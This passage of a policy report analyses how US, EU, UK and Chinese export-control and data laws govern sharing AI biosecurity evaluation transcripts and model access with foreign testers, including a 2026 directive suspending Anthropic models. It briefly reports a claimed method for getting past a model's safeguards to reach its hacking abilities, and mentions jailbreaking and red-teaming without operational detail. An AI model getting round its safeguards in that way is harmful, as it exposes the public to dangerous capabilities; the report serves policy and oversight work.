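BIS does not control a foreign institute's document that draws on American material if controlled US technology makes up no more than 25% of the document's value, or 10% for a few heavily sanctioned destinations, but the institute must first file a one-time report explaining the calculation. These thresholds suit engineering plans with a market price better than a virology transcript, because it is hard to see how anyone would price one dangerous paragraph.

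### Americans who assist weapons work

Another part of the EAR, § 744.6, restricts people's activities rather than information. It forbids "US persons" to support, without permission, the development, production or use of biological weapons anywhere in the world. Support includes any service the person knows "may assist or benefit" such work, and the rule applies even when all the information involved is foreign, published or otherwise free of controls, according to CSET.

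"US persons" covers citizens, permanent residents, US companies and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. A British red-teamer visiting San Francisco is therefore a US person when she asks the model for a transcript, even though she is a foreign person when a colleague shows her one.

Bloomfield and colleagues worry that the rule could apply to a researcher who gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen for use as a weapon. She has not helped any weapons programme, but she has deliberately produced something that resembles part of a weapon design, and the "may assist or benefit" standard is easy to meet. The three lawyers think the rule should not apply to her, because testing a model in good faith is fundamentally different from developing a weapon.

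The better reading is that a properly run test does not count as support for weapons development, because nobody in it is trying to develop a weapon. The rule also depends on what the person knows, and a tester who expects her findings to go to a safety team has little reason to think they will help an attacker. There is more doubt if she sends the transcript to someone whose plans she has not checked, because that person might actually be developing a weapon.

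But BIS has not adopted this reading in guidance, and a researcher who faces possible imprisonment may not want to rely on a good argument alone. She might refuse to ask the most revealing questions or leave the work to someone else. A written test plan that states the purpose of each exercise and who will see the results would not bind BIS, but it would at least be evidence of what she knew.

Under a related ITAR rule, a US person needs permission to help a foreign person develop or produce a military item, even if the information used is uncontrolled. This is another reason to keep evaluation work clearly separate from any foreign defence programme that employs the same specialists.

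### Lawful routes

If information has reached this point and the recipient is foreign, the sender has several options. The times below come mainly from Bloomfield and colleagues, who say a first authorisation from either department can take a month or more.

| Route | What it allows | Time | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence required (EAR) | Certain biological technology for Australia Group countries | Immediate, once the sender has classified the information | Does not cover military data or most other nationalities |
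| License Exception GOV (EAR) | Technology for foreign government bodies and international organisations in biodefence or counterproliferation work with the US or an allied government | No individual application | Official use only, and the transfer must meet every condition |
| BIS licence (EAR) | Repeated transfers to specified foreign parties, for several years if BIS agrees | A month or more at first | Does not cover parties or information outside its terms |
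| State Department authorisation (ITAR) | Repeated transfers of specified technical data to named foreign parties, also for several years | A month or more at first | Needed for virtually every foreign recipient, including close allies |
| Technology control plan | Limits who in an organisation can see controlled material | Depends on how long the organisation takes to set it up | Gives no permission to export |

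The first route allows more sharing than the debate sometimes suggests. Bloomfield and colleagues use Canadian, British and European specialists as examples, and most of their countries belong to the Australia Group. A developer could share results involving much of the biological technology that the EAR control with these specialists without a licence, whether they work in London or in the developer's own office. The developer must still classify the information correctly, because the route covers only "certain" technologies.

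Serious delays therefore arise when the specialist comes from outside the Group or the material counts as military technical data. In the second case, the delays affect even close allies, because the ITAR exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia exclude controlled information about biological agents. A developer can then either restrict the data to US persons or apply to the State Department.

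Many AI security institutes are in countries that already qualify for the first route, so License Exception GOV is more likely to help with a health or defence ministry outside the Australia Group. The ministry would have to be working with the United States or an ally on biodefence or on stopping the spread of weapons, and a general interest in AI safety might not be enough. A private evaluator abroad could not use the exception for its own commercial testing.

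For regular exchanges, a multiyear licence is probably the most useful of the slower routes. A developer that expects to test several models with the same foreign institute can apply once, before the first test, and then share results without applying again each time. But both sides have to know in advance who will take part. If evaluators discover halfway through a test that they need someone the licence does not cover, such as a specialist in an unusual virus, they face another delay.

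Technology control plans, which universities, national laboratories and defence companies already use, can accompany these routes, but a plan does not authorise anything. In an AI company, a plan would include logging what staff ask internal models, screening the people who can use those models, securing computers and rooms, training staff in the rules and auditing compliance. A foreign employee could then stay on the team and work on scores, software and harmless tasks, while colleagues with permission handled the controlled transcripts. This is usually better than removing her from the project, but it does not help when she is the only person who can judge the transcripts.

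Under Part 734, storing unclassified technology abroad or sending it across a border is not an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it and the sender does not deliberately store it in a country under a US arms embargo. An American evaluator can therefore keep an encrypted copy on a server in Ireland. But if a foreign colleague decrypts and reads the file, the sender needs the same permission as for giving him a paper copy. The sender also needs comparable permission to send him the key if the sender knows he will use it to open the file.

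While a licence application for a transcript is pending, the developer can still send a bare warning that a safeguard failed.

### Proposals for clearer rules

In October 2025, OpenAI asked the US government to change the rules. Its chief global affairs officer, Christopher Lehane, made the request in a letter to the White House science office that was mostly about electricity and manufacturing (Lehane, 2025). He wanted BIS and the State Department to give general authorisations for exports and deemed exports connected with AI safety work in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and "other sensitive domains", or to confirm that companies did not need authorisation, so that companies could work with "vetted personnel" without a long licence process.

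The letter does not say who would vet these people or what would disqualify them. Besides testing, it covers "other safety work", which could be very broad. OpenAI has an interest in needing fewer licences, but the request is still evidence that at least one large developer regards the rules as a practical obstacle.

Bloomfield and colleagues make a more detailed proposal, which begins with guidance from BIS and the State Department. The guidance would confirm that genuine biosecurity evaluations serve US national security, explain which licences fit them and promise to answer applications within a fixed time. BIS would also state that people who conduct such evaluations do not need a licence under the rule on US persons. That statement would take almost no effort and would remove the doubt that most alarms individual researchers.

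They would then create a licence exception under the EAR and a matching exemption under the ITAR, so that approved organisations could work with foreign specialists without applying each time. To reduce the risk of abuse, the agencies might limit the exception to people from low-risk countries and require organisations to screen staff, follow biosecurity protocols and keep records for the government to inspect. Periodic audits would check compliance. The lawyers want the same treatment for chemical, radiological and nuclear tests, since developers usually run these alongside the biological ones.

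The conditions matter because someone who wanted dangerous information could call their work "evaluation". A foreign researcher could join a test to collect the transcripts, or a company could describe ordinary research on dangerous organisms as safety work. Screening might catch the researcher, and an auditor could catch the company by asking which model the work was supposed to test. Neither check is perfect, and an audit cannot recover a transcript that has already leaked.

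The country limit would also make the exception less useful. If "low-risk" countries are roughly the members of the Australia Group, their specialists can already receive much of this information under the EAR without a licence. Most of the benefit would come from the matching ITAR exemption, which the government is likely to resist because it concerns the most sensitive data. Specialists from other countries would still need a licence, and a guaranteed response time might help them more than a safe harbour.

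It is unclear how much testing the current rules prevent. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that companies under commercial pressure may use only American testers or cut tests short, while rivals in countries without such controls move ahead. This is plausible given the short testing periods, but neither they nor Lehane names an evaluation that licensing delayed or stopped. The comparison with foreign rivals also depends on their countries' export controls, which a later section covers.

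If a public model gives controlled information to a foreign user, the company that developed it may be responsible for an unlawful export, according to Bloomfield and colleagues. Civil liability for export violations is strict, according to Just Security, so the company could be liable even if the user jailbroke the model. This risk gives companies a reason to find out what a model can do before releasing it. An exception for testing should therefore protect only the exchange of results among approved people, and leave the company responsible for any controlled information the public obtains from the released model.

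This incentive is not entirely reliable. A test report that documents a dangerous answer also records what the company knew, so a cautious legal department might prefer not to have one. Guidance could address this by promising lenient treatment to companies that test, report what they find and fix the problems.

As of December 2026, neither BIS nor the State Department appears to have answered these requests publicly. Much of BIS's recent work has concerned computer chips. In January 2026, for example, it moved some advanced chips from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026).

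BIS has shown in its guidance on chips that it can give the kind of reassurance evaluators want. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that BIS told bona fide data centre operators who otherwise followed the rules that they did not have to stop using their equipment, at least until further notice. BIS could add a similar paragraph for bona fide evaluators without a new regulation. The same law firm reported in October 2026 that a proposed rule would ease defence export controls, so anyone planning to send military technical data should check whether the final version changes the treatment of biological agents.

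## When access to the model is itself the export

A report on a model covers only what its testers thought to test. An evaluator abroad who doubts a low score has to rerun the questions with different prompts and tools, and one who wants to know whether a safeguard holds has to try to break it. When OpenAI updated GPT-6.2 Astra during SecureBio's test, SecureBio could query the new version and confirm that the refusals had improved. A foreign institute with only the preliminary findings would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of the change.

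### Three ways to give access

The developer can hand over the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. With the weights and enough computers, an institute can run the model, retrain it to remove its refusals and examine its internal workings. The institute can also ask questions without the developer seeing them, which matters if the questions draw on classified intelligence. But the developer cannot take the copy back, and anyone who stole it would have the model without the developer's separate filters.

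Remote queries are less risky. The evaluator's software sends prompts to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API), and only the answers cross the border. The developer can record every prompt and cut off access at any time. Remote access is enough for question sets, red-teaming and most longer tasks, provided the developer offers a version without classifiers.

A tester can also travel to the developer's office and use the model there under supervision. This suits a version the developer does not want to put online, such as one with no biological safeguards. But testing this way is slow, and the supervising staff learn what the tester is looking for.

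Sending weights abroad most resembles an ordinary export, because a file leaves the country. A supervised visit to an American office may involve a deemed export. In each case, an answer that contains controlled technology needs the same checks as a document that contains it. It is harder to say whether US law also controls access to the model when all the answers are harmless.

### The control on weights that BIS never enforced

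BIS briefly had a written rule about weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it published the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule was mostly about chips, but it also added an entry to the Commerce Control List, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models (those whose developers keep the weights private). According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, a companion rule extended the control to some weights produced abroad.

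Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply in full. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, as Miller & Chevalier recount. BIS then declined to enforce the rule, but the entry stayed in the regulations. BIS formally removed it on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The list therefore no longer has an entry specifically for model weights. The catch-all controls still apply to weights, and BIS can still write to a particular company to require a licence. The risk of theft is now probably a bigger obstacle than export law to sharing weights with a friendly government's institute.

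### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026, BIS used its power to write to individual companies and sent Anthropic a letter covering two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 was available only to approved organisations. Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public a few days earlier, was essentially the same model with added safeguards.

A letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its foreign employees in the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so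 it switched off both models for everyone and kept its other models running.

Concern about cyber capability, not biology, prompted the export controls. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. The method reportedly gave access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

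Anthropic disputed this. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It also said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find too. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the letter contained no details that outsiders could use to check its account.

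On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the organisations that regained access as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed unavailable until the Commerce Department lifted the whole directive on June 30. Anthropic restored the model the next day, after introducing nationality checks, according to SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*.

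Mythos 5 became available again before Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. This was probably because Anthropic knew exactly who was using Mythos 5, whereas Fable 5 was open to the public. Foreign testers are also a small, known group, so the government could exempt them in the same way.

It is unclear how much foreign AI security institutes lost in June. Britain's AISI had spent part of the preceding weeks attacking Fable's safeguards alongside US officials and private testers, so it had finished at least some of its work. No published account of the directive mentions an exception for allied governments, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered cyber defenders from international partners. AISI almost certainly lost any access it still had on June 12, along with everyone else, but no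 account describes an interrupted test.

The directive applied to the models as a whole, so anyone abroad using them for biological tests would have had to stop, even though nobody had complained about biology. The ban also applied to foreigners inside the United States, so foreign testers could not have regained access by traveling there.

### Is a remote query an export?

The June 12 letter relied on two provisions. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

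Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But § 744.22 concerns particular countries, while the letter applied to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Mayer Brown call that scope unprecedented. Concern about Chinese military intelligence does not obviously justify cutting off a British government tester.

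Another objection is that a model may not be something these rules control. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Under the rules, technology means information necessary for developing, producing or using some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. In a biological case, BIS could at least point to the pathogens on its list, but it would still have to explain how a general-purpose model, most of whose users never mention a pathogen, counts as information necessary for producing one.

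The objection that matters most to foreign testers is BIS's view, given in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software on someone else's server is not an export if the user receives neither the technology nor the source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown wrote at the end of June. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes similar guidance on renting out computing power, in which BIS reasoned that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

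The government could reply that a language model differs from rented computing power because it can give users technical information they did not have before, whereas a rented server only returns the results of their own programs. This is a reasonable argument for controlling answers that contain controlled technology, which the EAR already do, but not for controlling every answer. For example, a virologist in London who asks a model to summarise a published paper receives nothing that the EAR restrict.

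Congress has considered a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would authorise BIS to regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown treat the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have this authority. The bill alone does not prove that, because legislators sometimes pass a law merely to settle a doubt. But the inference is stronger here because, according to WilmerHale, BIS itself had pushed for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the change. The bill had not become law by November 18, 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

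A court might have settled the question. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government in Washington to have the directive cancelled. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It argued, among other things, that the directive exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act. A week later the Commerce Department lifted the directive. No decision appears to have been reported as of December 2026, and the court may never rule on the main question, since it could find that nothing is left to cancel.

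The better reading of the law is that a remote query is not an export of the model, although an answer containing controlled technology may be an export of that technology. But the Commerce Department does not seem to have abandoned the theory behind its letter, so a developer cannot assume that BIS will apply the older opinions next time.

### The November rule on chips

BIS has since gone further with remote access to hardware. The rule that removed the control on weights also requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows the centre will supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027.

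The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as covering chips and servers. The rule does not make a prompt from a British or Canadian tester an export, but it could matter to a developer that wants a Chinese company to test its model. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS also counts computing power toward the rule's limit when a data centre supplies it to a non-Chinese customer that provides models to a Chinese company. One evaluation would probably use only a small part of that limit, but the limit applies to everything the data centre supplies to such companies, so the developer should ask its cloud provider how much is left.

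WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority for all of this rule as well. So the government has acted twice in six months as if it already had the power over remote access that BIS had asked Congress to grant.

### American review comes first

On June 2, 2026, ten days before the Anthropic letter, the White House issued Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary framework for developers to give the federal government access to certain advanced models before release. The review can last up to 30 days and focuses on cyber capabilities and other national security concerns. The order expressly creates no licensing or approval requirement. When HSF Kramer wrote about it in late June, the government had not yet published the procedures or defined which models it covered.

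HSF Kramer doubt that the review is really voluntary, because a company that stays out risks sudden export controls. Taking part may not protect a company either. HSF Kramer say Anthropic showed the government its model before release and worked with the government to reduce the risks, but still received the June 12 letter. In the same month, the administration reportedly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved organisations first.

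Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving it to the UK's AISI for testing, although similar American organisations had access, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not have the model either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

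Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and described this as the policy for "every new frontier model". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the request had been made.

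AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that the institute still tested some of the most capable models before release, including GPT-6 Astra. His account is consistent with the official's statement if American testers saw Astra first.

Even a short delay could keep foreign testers from examining a model before its release. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra only 22 days before its public release. If a developer allowed the same time and American officials used their full 30 days first, a foreign institute would receive the model after the public did. It could still find problems, but the developer would have to fix them while people were using the model.

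None of the reports suggests that the September request was a legal order, so a developer could presumably refuse it, though it might not want to after June.

### Keeping foreign testers connected

A developer can prepare for another directive by agreeing on **named-user authorisations**. Before a test, it would list the foreign institute's testers, the model versions they need, the purpose of the work and the security measures at both ends. BIS has little reason to license access that does not currently need a licence, so the developer would ask for an advisory opinion instead. It would also keep a complete licence application ready to file on the day a letter arrives. The June 26 exemption is a useful precedent because it covered organisations together with their foreign employees. Anthropic's partners waited two weeks for that exemption, and a prepared list might shorten the wait.

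There should be a quick way to add specialists to the list during a test. Any licence for controlled answers should cover everyone on the list, or a tester might be allowed to use the model but not to read what it produces. BIS could still override an advisory opinion with a new letter.

**Nationality records** would help the developer carry out a narrower order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls are much easier to apply to 20 testers than to a public service with millions of users. The institute can confirm each tester's citizenships and permanent residence, and the developer can give each tester a separate account that it can switch on and off. Collecting this information raises problems under data protection law.

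Even with such records, a British tester would have lost access on June 12, because the letter excluded all foreigners. But American evaluators could have kept working, and foreign testers could return within hours of an exemption.

That makes **fallback reports** possible. Before the test begins, the foreign institute gives its question sets, marking rules and preferred settings to an American evaluator or to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart. If the institute loses access, the American staff run the tests and send back the scores, which are usually not controlled. They check any transcripts separately. The institute should also save its findings as it goes, so that it does not lose the first week's results if access is shut down in the second week.

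A fallback report is a poor substitute for red-teaming, where testers base each question on the last answer. Under a directive like the one in June, BIS could well decide that a foreign colleague has been given access if an American gets around this by typing in the colleague's prompts and reading the answers aloud. Running a fixed set of tests and reporting the results is safer.

These preparations help less with a request like the one in September, because there is no licence to apply for. The developer's best option is probably to change its timetable. It could submit the model for American review earlier, or ask CAISI and AISI to test it together, so that the foreign institute still has time to find a weakness before release.

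## Export controls and weapons law in Europe, the United Kingdom and China

A US licence authorises a transfer only under US law. Suppose an institute in Paris tests a Californian developer's model and obtains a transcript with correct advice on producing a listed pathogen. Sending that transcript back to California is an export from the European Union, even though the developer's own model wrote the text. The institute has to ask much the same questions as an American sender, but the EU and US answers differ most for unpublished drafts and for foreign colleagues who are already on site.

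### What counts as an export from the EU

The EU's main export control law is *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), which applies directly in every member state. It requires an authorisation to export anything listed in its Annex I, which includes technology. Emailing listed technology to someone outside the EU is an export, as is describing it to them over the telephone or making it available to them electronically. Putting a controlled transcript in a shared folder may therefore be an export as soon as a colleague in Nairobi can open it.

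The US rules exempt strongly encrypted files, but the Regulation does not. Its preamble suggests only that governments could deal with cloud storage through general licences or agreed interpretations. An evaluator in the EU should ask the national licensing authority before relying on encryption.

The EU definition of technology is about as narrow as the American one. Annex I, as set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), controls technology "required" to develop, produce or use listed goods. The European Commission's guidance for researchers, *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), defines this as the part of the information that gives an item its controlled characteristics. Its examples are computer chips and steel, which have measurable thresholds. Pathogens are listed by name, so the guidance gives an evaluator less help in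 deciding which step of a procedure is controlled.

The same guidance gives brochures, performance figures and broad descriptions of a process as examples of material that is usually too general to control. A model's test score is much closer to a performance figure than to a production manual. The European Commission also says that a whole paper rarely meets the definition, and that only the passages that meet it need a licence. A sender can therefore remove those passages and send the rest.

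Unlisted items can need an authorisation too. An exporter needs one if the national authority says that an item may be intended for a biological weapon. An exporter who already knows that an item is intended for one must notify the authority, which decides whether to require an authorisation. Member states may also require one when the exporter only suspects such a use, and the Flemish and Walloon regions of Belgium do so, according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2026). The same file could therefore need an authorisation if it is exported from Antwerp but not if it is exported from a country without such a rule.

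The weapons-related uses in this catch-all include "detection" and "identification", which are mostly defensive activities. If a company sends an unpublished detection method to a foreign biodefence laboratory, the rule may therefore cover the method even if the laboratory's intentions are good.

### Drafts and basic research

Under the EAR, a researcher can usually send a draft to a foreign reviewer without a licence if she intends to publish all of it. The European Commission's guidance, by contrast, exempts only information already in the public domain. Intending to publish a draft does not exempt it, and publishing controlled technology without an authorisation may itself break the law.

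In the Commission's example, a researcher wants to send an article containing controlled technology to an American journal. A general authorisation covers the United States, but she cannot use it because she knows the journal will make the article available worldwide. She has to ask her national authority whether to cut the controlled passages, restrict access to them or apply for a licence. The guidance is not binding, and a national authority could be more lenient, but she should check with it before submitting.

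Information also stays outside the public domain if its owner decides case by case who may see it. Information that requires a fee or registration can still be in the public domain, as long as anyone can pay or register. Microsoft's screening data, which IBBIS shares through tiered access, would not qualify because a committee checks each applicant. If those files contained listed technology, an EU sender would need another exemption or an authorisation.

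The exemption for basic scientific research covers work done mainly to discover fundamental principles, without a specific practical aim. The Commission suggests judging this by Technology Readiness Levels, a nine-step scale of how close a technology is to practical use. Results from levels 1 and 2 generally qualify, those from levels 3 and 4 need case-by-case decisions, and those from higher levels do not qualify. Industry funding counts against the exemption, especially if the company can review publications.

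Few pre-release safety tests would qualify as basic research, because they have a practical aim and the developer often pays for them and reads the report first. A university study of how language models reason about biology would be more likely to qualify.

### Close partners and foreign colleagues

EU exporters can send most listed items to close partner countries under a general authorisation called EU001, without applying for each transfer. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union put the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Iceland on the list. The United Kingdom joined it after leaving the EU (European Commission, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*, 2026). Transfers between member states need no authorisation unless they involve a small set of especially sensitive items or,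 in some cases, the sender knows that the information will go on to a country outside the EU.

EU001 excludes some items, including pathogens themselves, so a sender should check whether the current exclusions also cover the technology being sent. The sender also cannot use EU001 if they know that the recipient will pass the information to a country it does not cover. This complicates sharing within the international network of AI security institutes, because Kenya, Singapore and South Korea belong to the network but are not EU001 destinations. South Korea is in the Australia Group, so an American developer may be able to send biological technology to the South Korean institute without a licence when a French developer cannot.

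Another authorisation, EU007, lets a company share technology with wholly owned subsidiaries or sister companies in 16 countries, including India, Singapore and South Korea. The recipient must keep the technology within the group, use it for commercial product development and return it to the exporter when the work ends. A European developer might use EU007 to give its engineers in Singapore a safeguard update that contained controlled technology, but not to brief Singapore's government.

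For everyone else, the exporter applies to the national authority for an individual licence. In 2024 member states issued 18,549 individual licences and reported 487 denials, according to the European Commission. The low number of denials is only mildly reassuring, because the figures cover every kind of dual-use item, including nuclear equipment and information security products, and so are weak evidence of how authorities treat biological information. *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items* (Brockmann and Héau, 2025) reports that many smaller exporters apply for individual licences because they cannot tell whether a general one covers them. It also reports that most licensing authorities' staff and funding have not grown as fast as their workload. A small non-profit evaluator should allow time to work out which licence it needs and to wait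 for a decision.

The EU has no deemed export rule like the American one. If an evaluator in Berlin shows a controlled transcript to a Brazilian colleague who lives there, the technology has not left the EU. The nearest equivalent is the control on "technical assistance", which covers advice, training and passing on working knowledge. It depends on residence rather than nationality, so it can apply to help for someone who lives outside the EU and is visiting temporarily.

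Even then, the evaluator needs an authorisation only if the authority has told him that the items concerned may be intended for a weapon or certain military uses. If he already knows they are intended for such a use, he must notify the authority. EU law exempts public information, basic research, the official work of member states' agencies, and assistance to residents of the EU001 countries. Governments may again add stricter rules based on suspicion.

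A visitor can become an exporter, though. The University of Liège's *List of potential situations triggering (or not) controls on technical assistance* describes a foreign researcher who joins a project on listed items in an EU laboratory and advises her home laboratory by video call. The university tells its staff that this requires an authorisation or a notification. The host and a visiting evaluator should agree in advance on what she may discuss with her own institute.

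The Commission is evaluating the whole Regulation, including whether the rules have promoted international research collaboration, and its consultation closed on September 11, 2026, according to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*. A general authorisation for AI safety testing, like the licence exception Bloomfield and colleagues want in the United States, would be one way to promote such collaboration.

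### Britain's weapons-purpose controls

When Britain left the EU, it kept the EU's 2009 Regulation in domestic law and began to amend its own list of controlled items. The Export Control Order 2008 contains further national controls and the criminal penalties. Northern Ireland instead applies the EU's 2021 Regulation, and the British government issues licences for exports from there to countries outside the EU. An evaluator with offices in London and Belfast must therefore follow both sets of rules.

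British rules on listed technology are similar to the EU's. Emailing it abroad counts as an export, but public information and basic scientific research are exempt. Since Brexit, emailing listed technology from London to Paris can require a licence, although Britain offers open general licences for many transfers to EU countries and other close partners. The sender usually has to register before using one and must check which items the licence excludes.

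The Order also controls unlisted technology based on its intended use. A sender needs permission if the government has told them, or they know, that the technology is for use in connection with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In some cases a sender who only suspects this also needs permission, unless they have made reasonable enquiries and are satisfied that the use is innocent. These controls cover transfers in person, and they can apply to transfers inside Britain if the sender knows that the weapons use will take place abroad.

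Apart from that, British law does not treat a conversation with a foreign colleague in London as an export. The government checks some foreign students and researchers in sensitive subjects through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme before they arrive, so the visa system serves part of the purpose of America's deemed export rule.

AISI could therefore show a British-made transcript to an Indian member of staff without an export licence. The American rules on foreign staff would still apply to any controlled US technology in the transcript. AISI should record where each sensitive passage came from, or it will have to apply those rules to everything.

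### How Australia Group lists become law

The US, EU and UK control lists are similar because all three draw on the Australia Group's lists. The Group has no legal power over exporters. Its members agree on common lists of pathogens, toxins, chemicals and equipment, and each member then writes them into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, calls the lists de facto international standards, and many countries outside the Group use them too. Albania and Montenegro formally committed to the Group's rules in 2025 without becoming members.

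Changes to export controls take time to reach exporters. In the EU, the export control groups' 2023 decisions took effect in November 2024, and changes from 2024 did so in November 2025. AEB's *Check your material master*, a software company's guide for exporters, reports that the next version of the EU list appeared on November 19, 2026. During these delays, a transfer may need a licence from one member of the Group but not from another.

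The Group's lists cover technology directly associated with listed pathogens and toxins, as far as each member's law allows. This applies to transfers of data and to technical assistance. The lists exempt public information, basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application. They cover software only where an entry mentions it, such as certain software for machines that build DNA. These entries do not cover general-purpose AI models, although a model's answer can contain listed technology.

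Australia Group members have discussed AI but have published almost nothing about their conclusions. The Australia Group (2025) reported after its July meeting that members had discussed emerging technology including AI "and noted both its benefits and risks". The Australia Group (2026) repeated those words after its meeting in Paris the following June. Both statements announced changes to the Group's control lists, but neither mentioned a control on AI models. The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* (2025) urges the Group to give the subject priority.

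Dozens of governments would copy an entry for AI models. The problem that Anthropic's testers faced in June 2026 could then arise for foreign testers in every member country. The Group could do more good, and do it sooner, by publishing a shared interpretation of when a test transcript counts as technology.

### China's controls on exports and data

China is not a member of the Australia Group, though its own control list includes many of the same items. Its Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, applies to goods, technologies and services, including technical documents and data about controlled items. The law covers transfers out of China, as well as Chinese citizens and organisations that provide controlled items to foreign organisations or individuals. The wording on the latter does not require anything to cross a border, so a researcher in Shanghai who shows a controlled result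 to a British visitor may need a licence.

In December 2024 a single set of Chinese regulations on dual-use items replaced several older ones, including those on biological agents. The Ministry of Commerce can grant a licence for one transaction or a general licence that lasts up to three years. It has 45 working days to decide on an application, more than twice as long as SecureBio's entire test of GPT-6.2 Astra. Exporters need a licence for an unlisted item if they know, should know or have heard from the authorities that it may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, terrorism or harm to China's national security. The national security ground is broad, and a sender cannot easily predict how officials will apply it to a report on a Chinese model's weaknesses.

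China's Data Security Law of 2021 also bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without the approval of the Chinese authorities. The law does not define "law enforcement body". A Chinese developer could reasonably argue that Britain's AISI is not one, because it has no power to punish companies. The argument is weaker for the EU's AI Office, which can fine companies, and fails for a police force investigating a suspicious user.

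In China, "important data", meaning information that could endanger national security or public health if it leaked, must pass a government security assessment before it leaves the country. Since March 2024, companies have not had to apply for the assessment unless the authorities have told them, or announced publicly, that their data is important. This makes it easier to share routine test results, but sharing a transcript about a dangerous pathogen is riskier because officials could decide that such records are important after the exchange has begun. Separate rules cover human genetic data and state secrets.

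Chinese experts have nevertheless supported more exchange. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) calls on governments to set up international information sharing about AI and biological threats, and on each to name one official contact point. A biosecurity centre at Tianjin University, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing-linked group Concordia AI endorsed it, as did American, British, Indian and Russian organisations. None of these organisations can grant an export licence, but a contact point inside the Chinese government could tell a developer which approval it needs.

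### Sending information from the United States to China

The licence-free route for Australia Group members does not extend to China, so an American sender generally needs a BIS licence to send technology on listed pathogens there. BIS reviews each application individually and considers whether the transfer would contribute materially to a biological weapon. The deemed export rule applies the same requirement to sharing this technology with most Chinese citizens working in California.

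A sender needs a licence to export items subject to the EAR to organisations on BIS's Entity List, even if the items are not on a control list. The Entity List covers organisations in both biology and AI, including China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences, the developer Zhipu AI and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. BIS also extended the list to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, but suspended that rule for a year in November 2025. A sender should check whether the rule is now in force and who owns the recipient.

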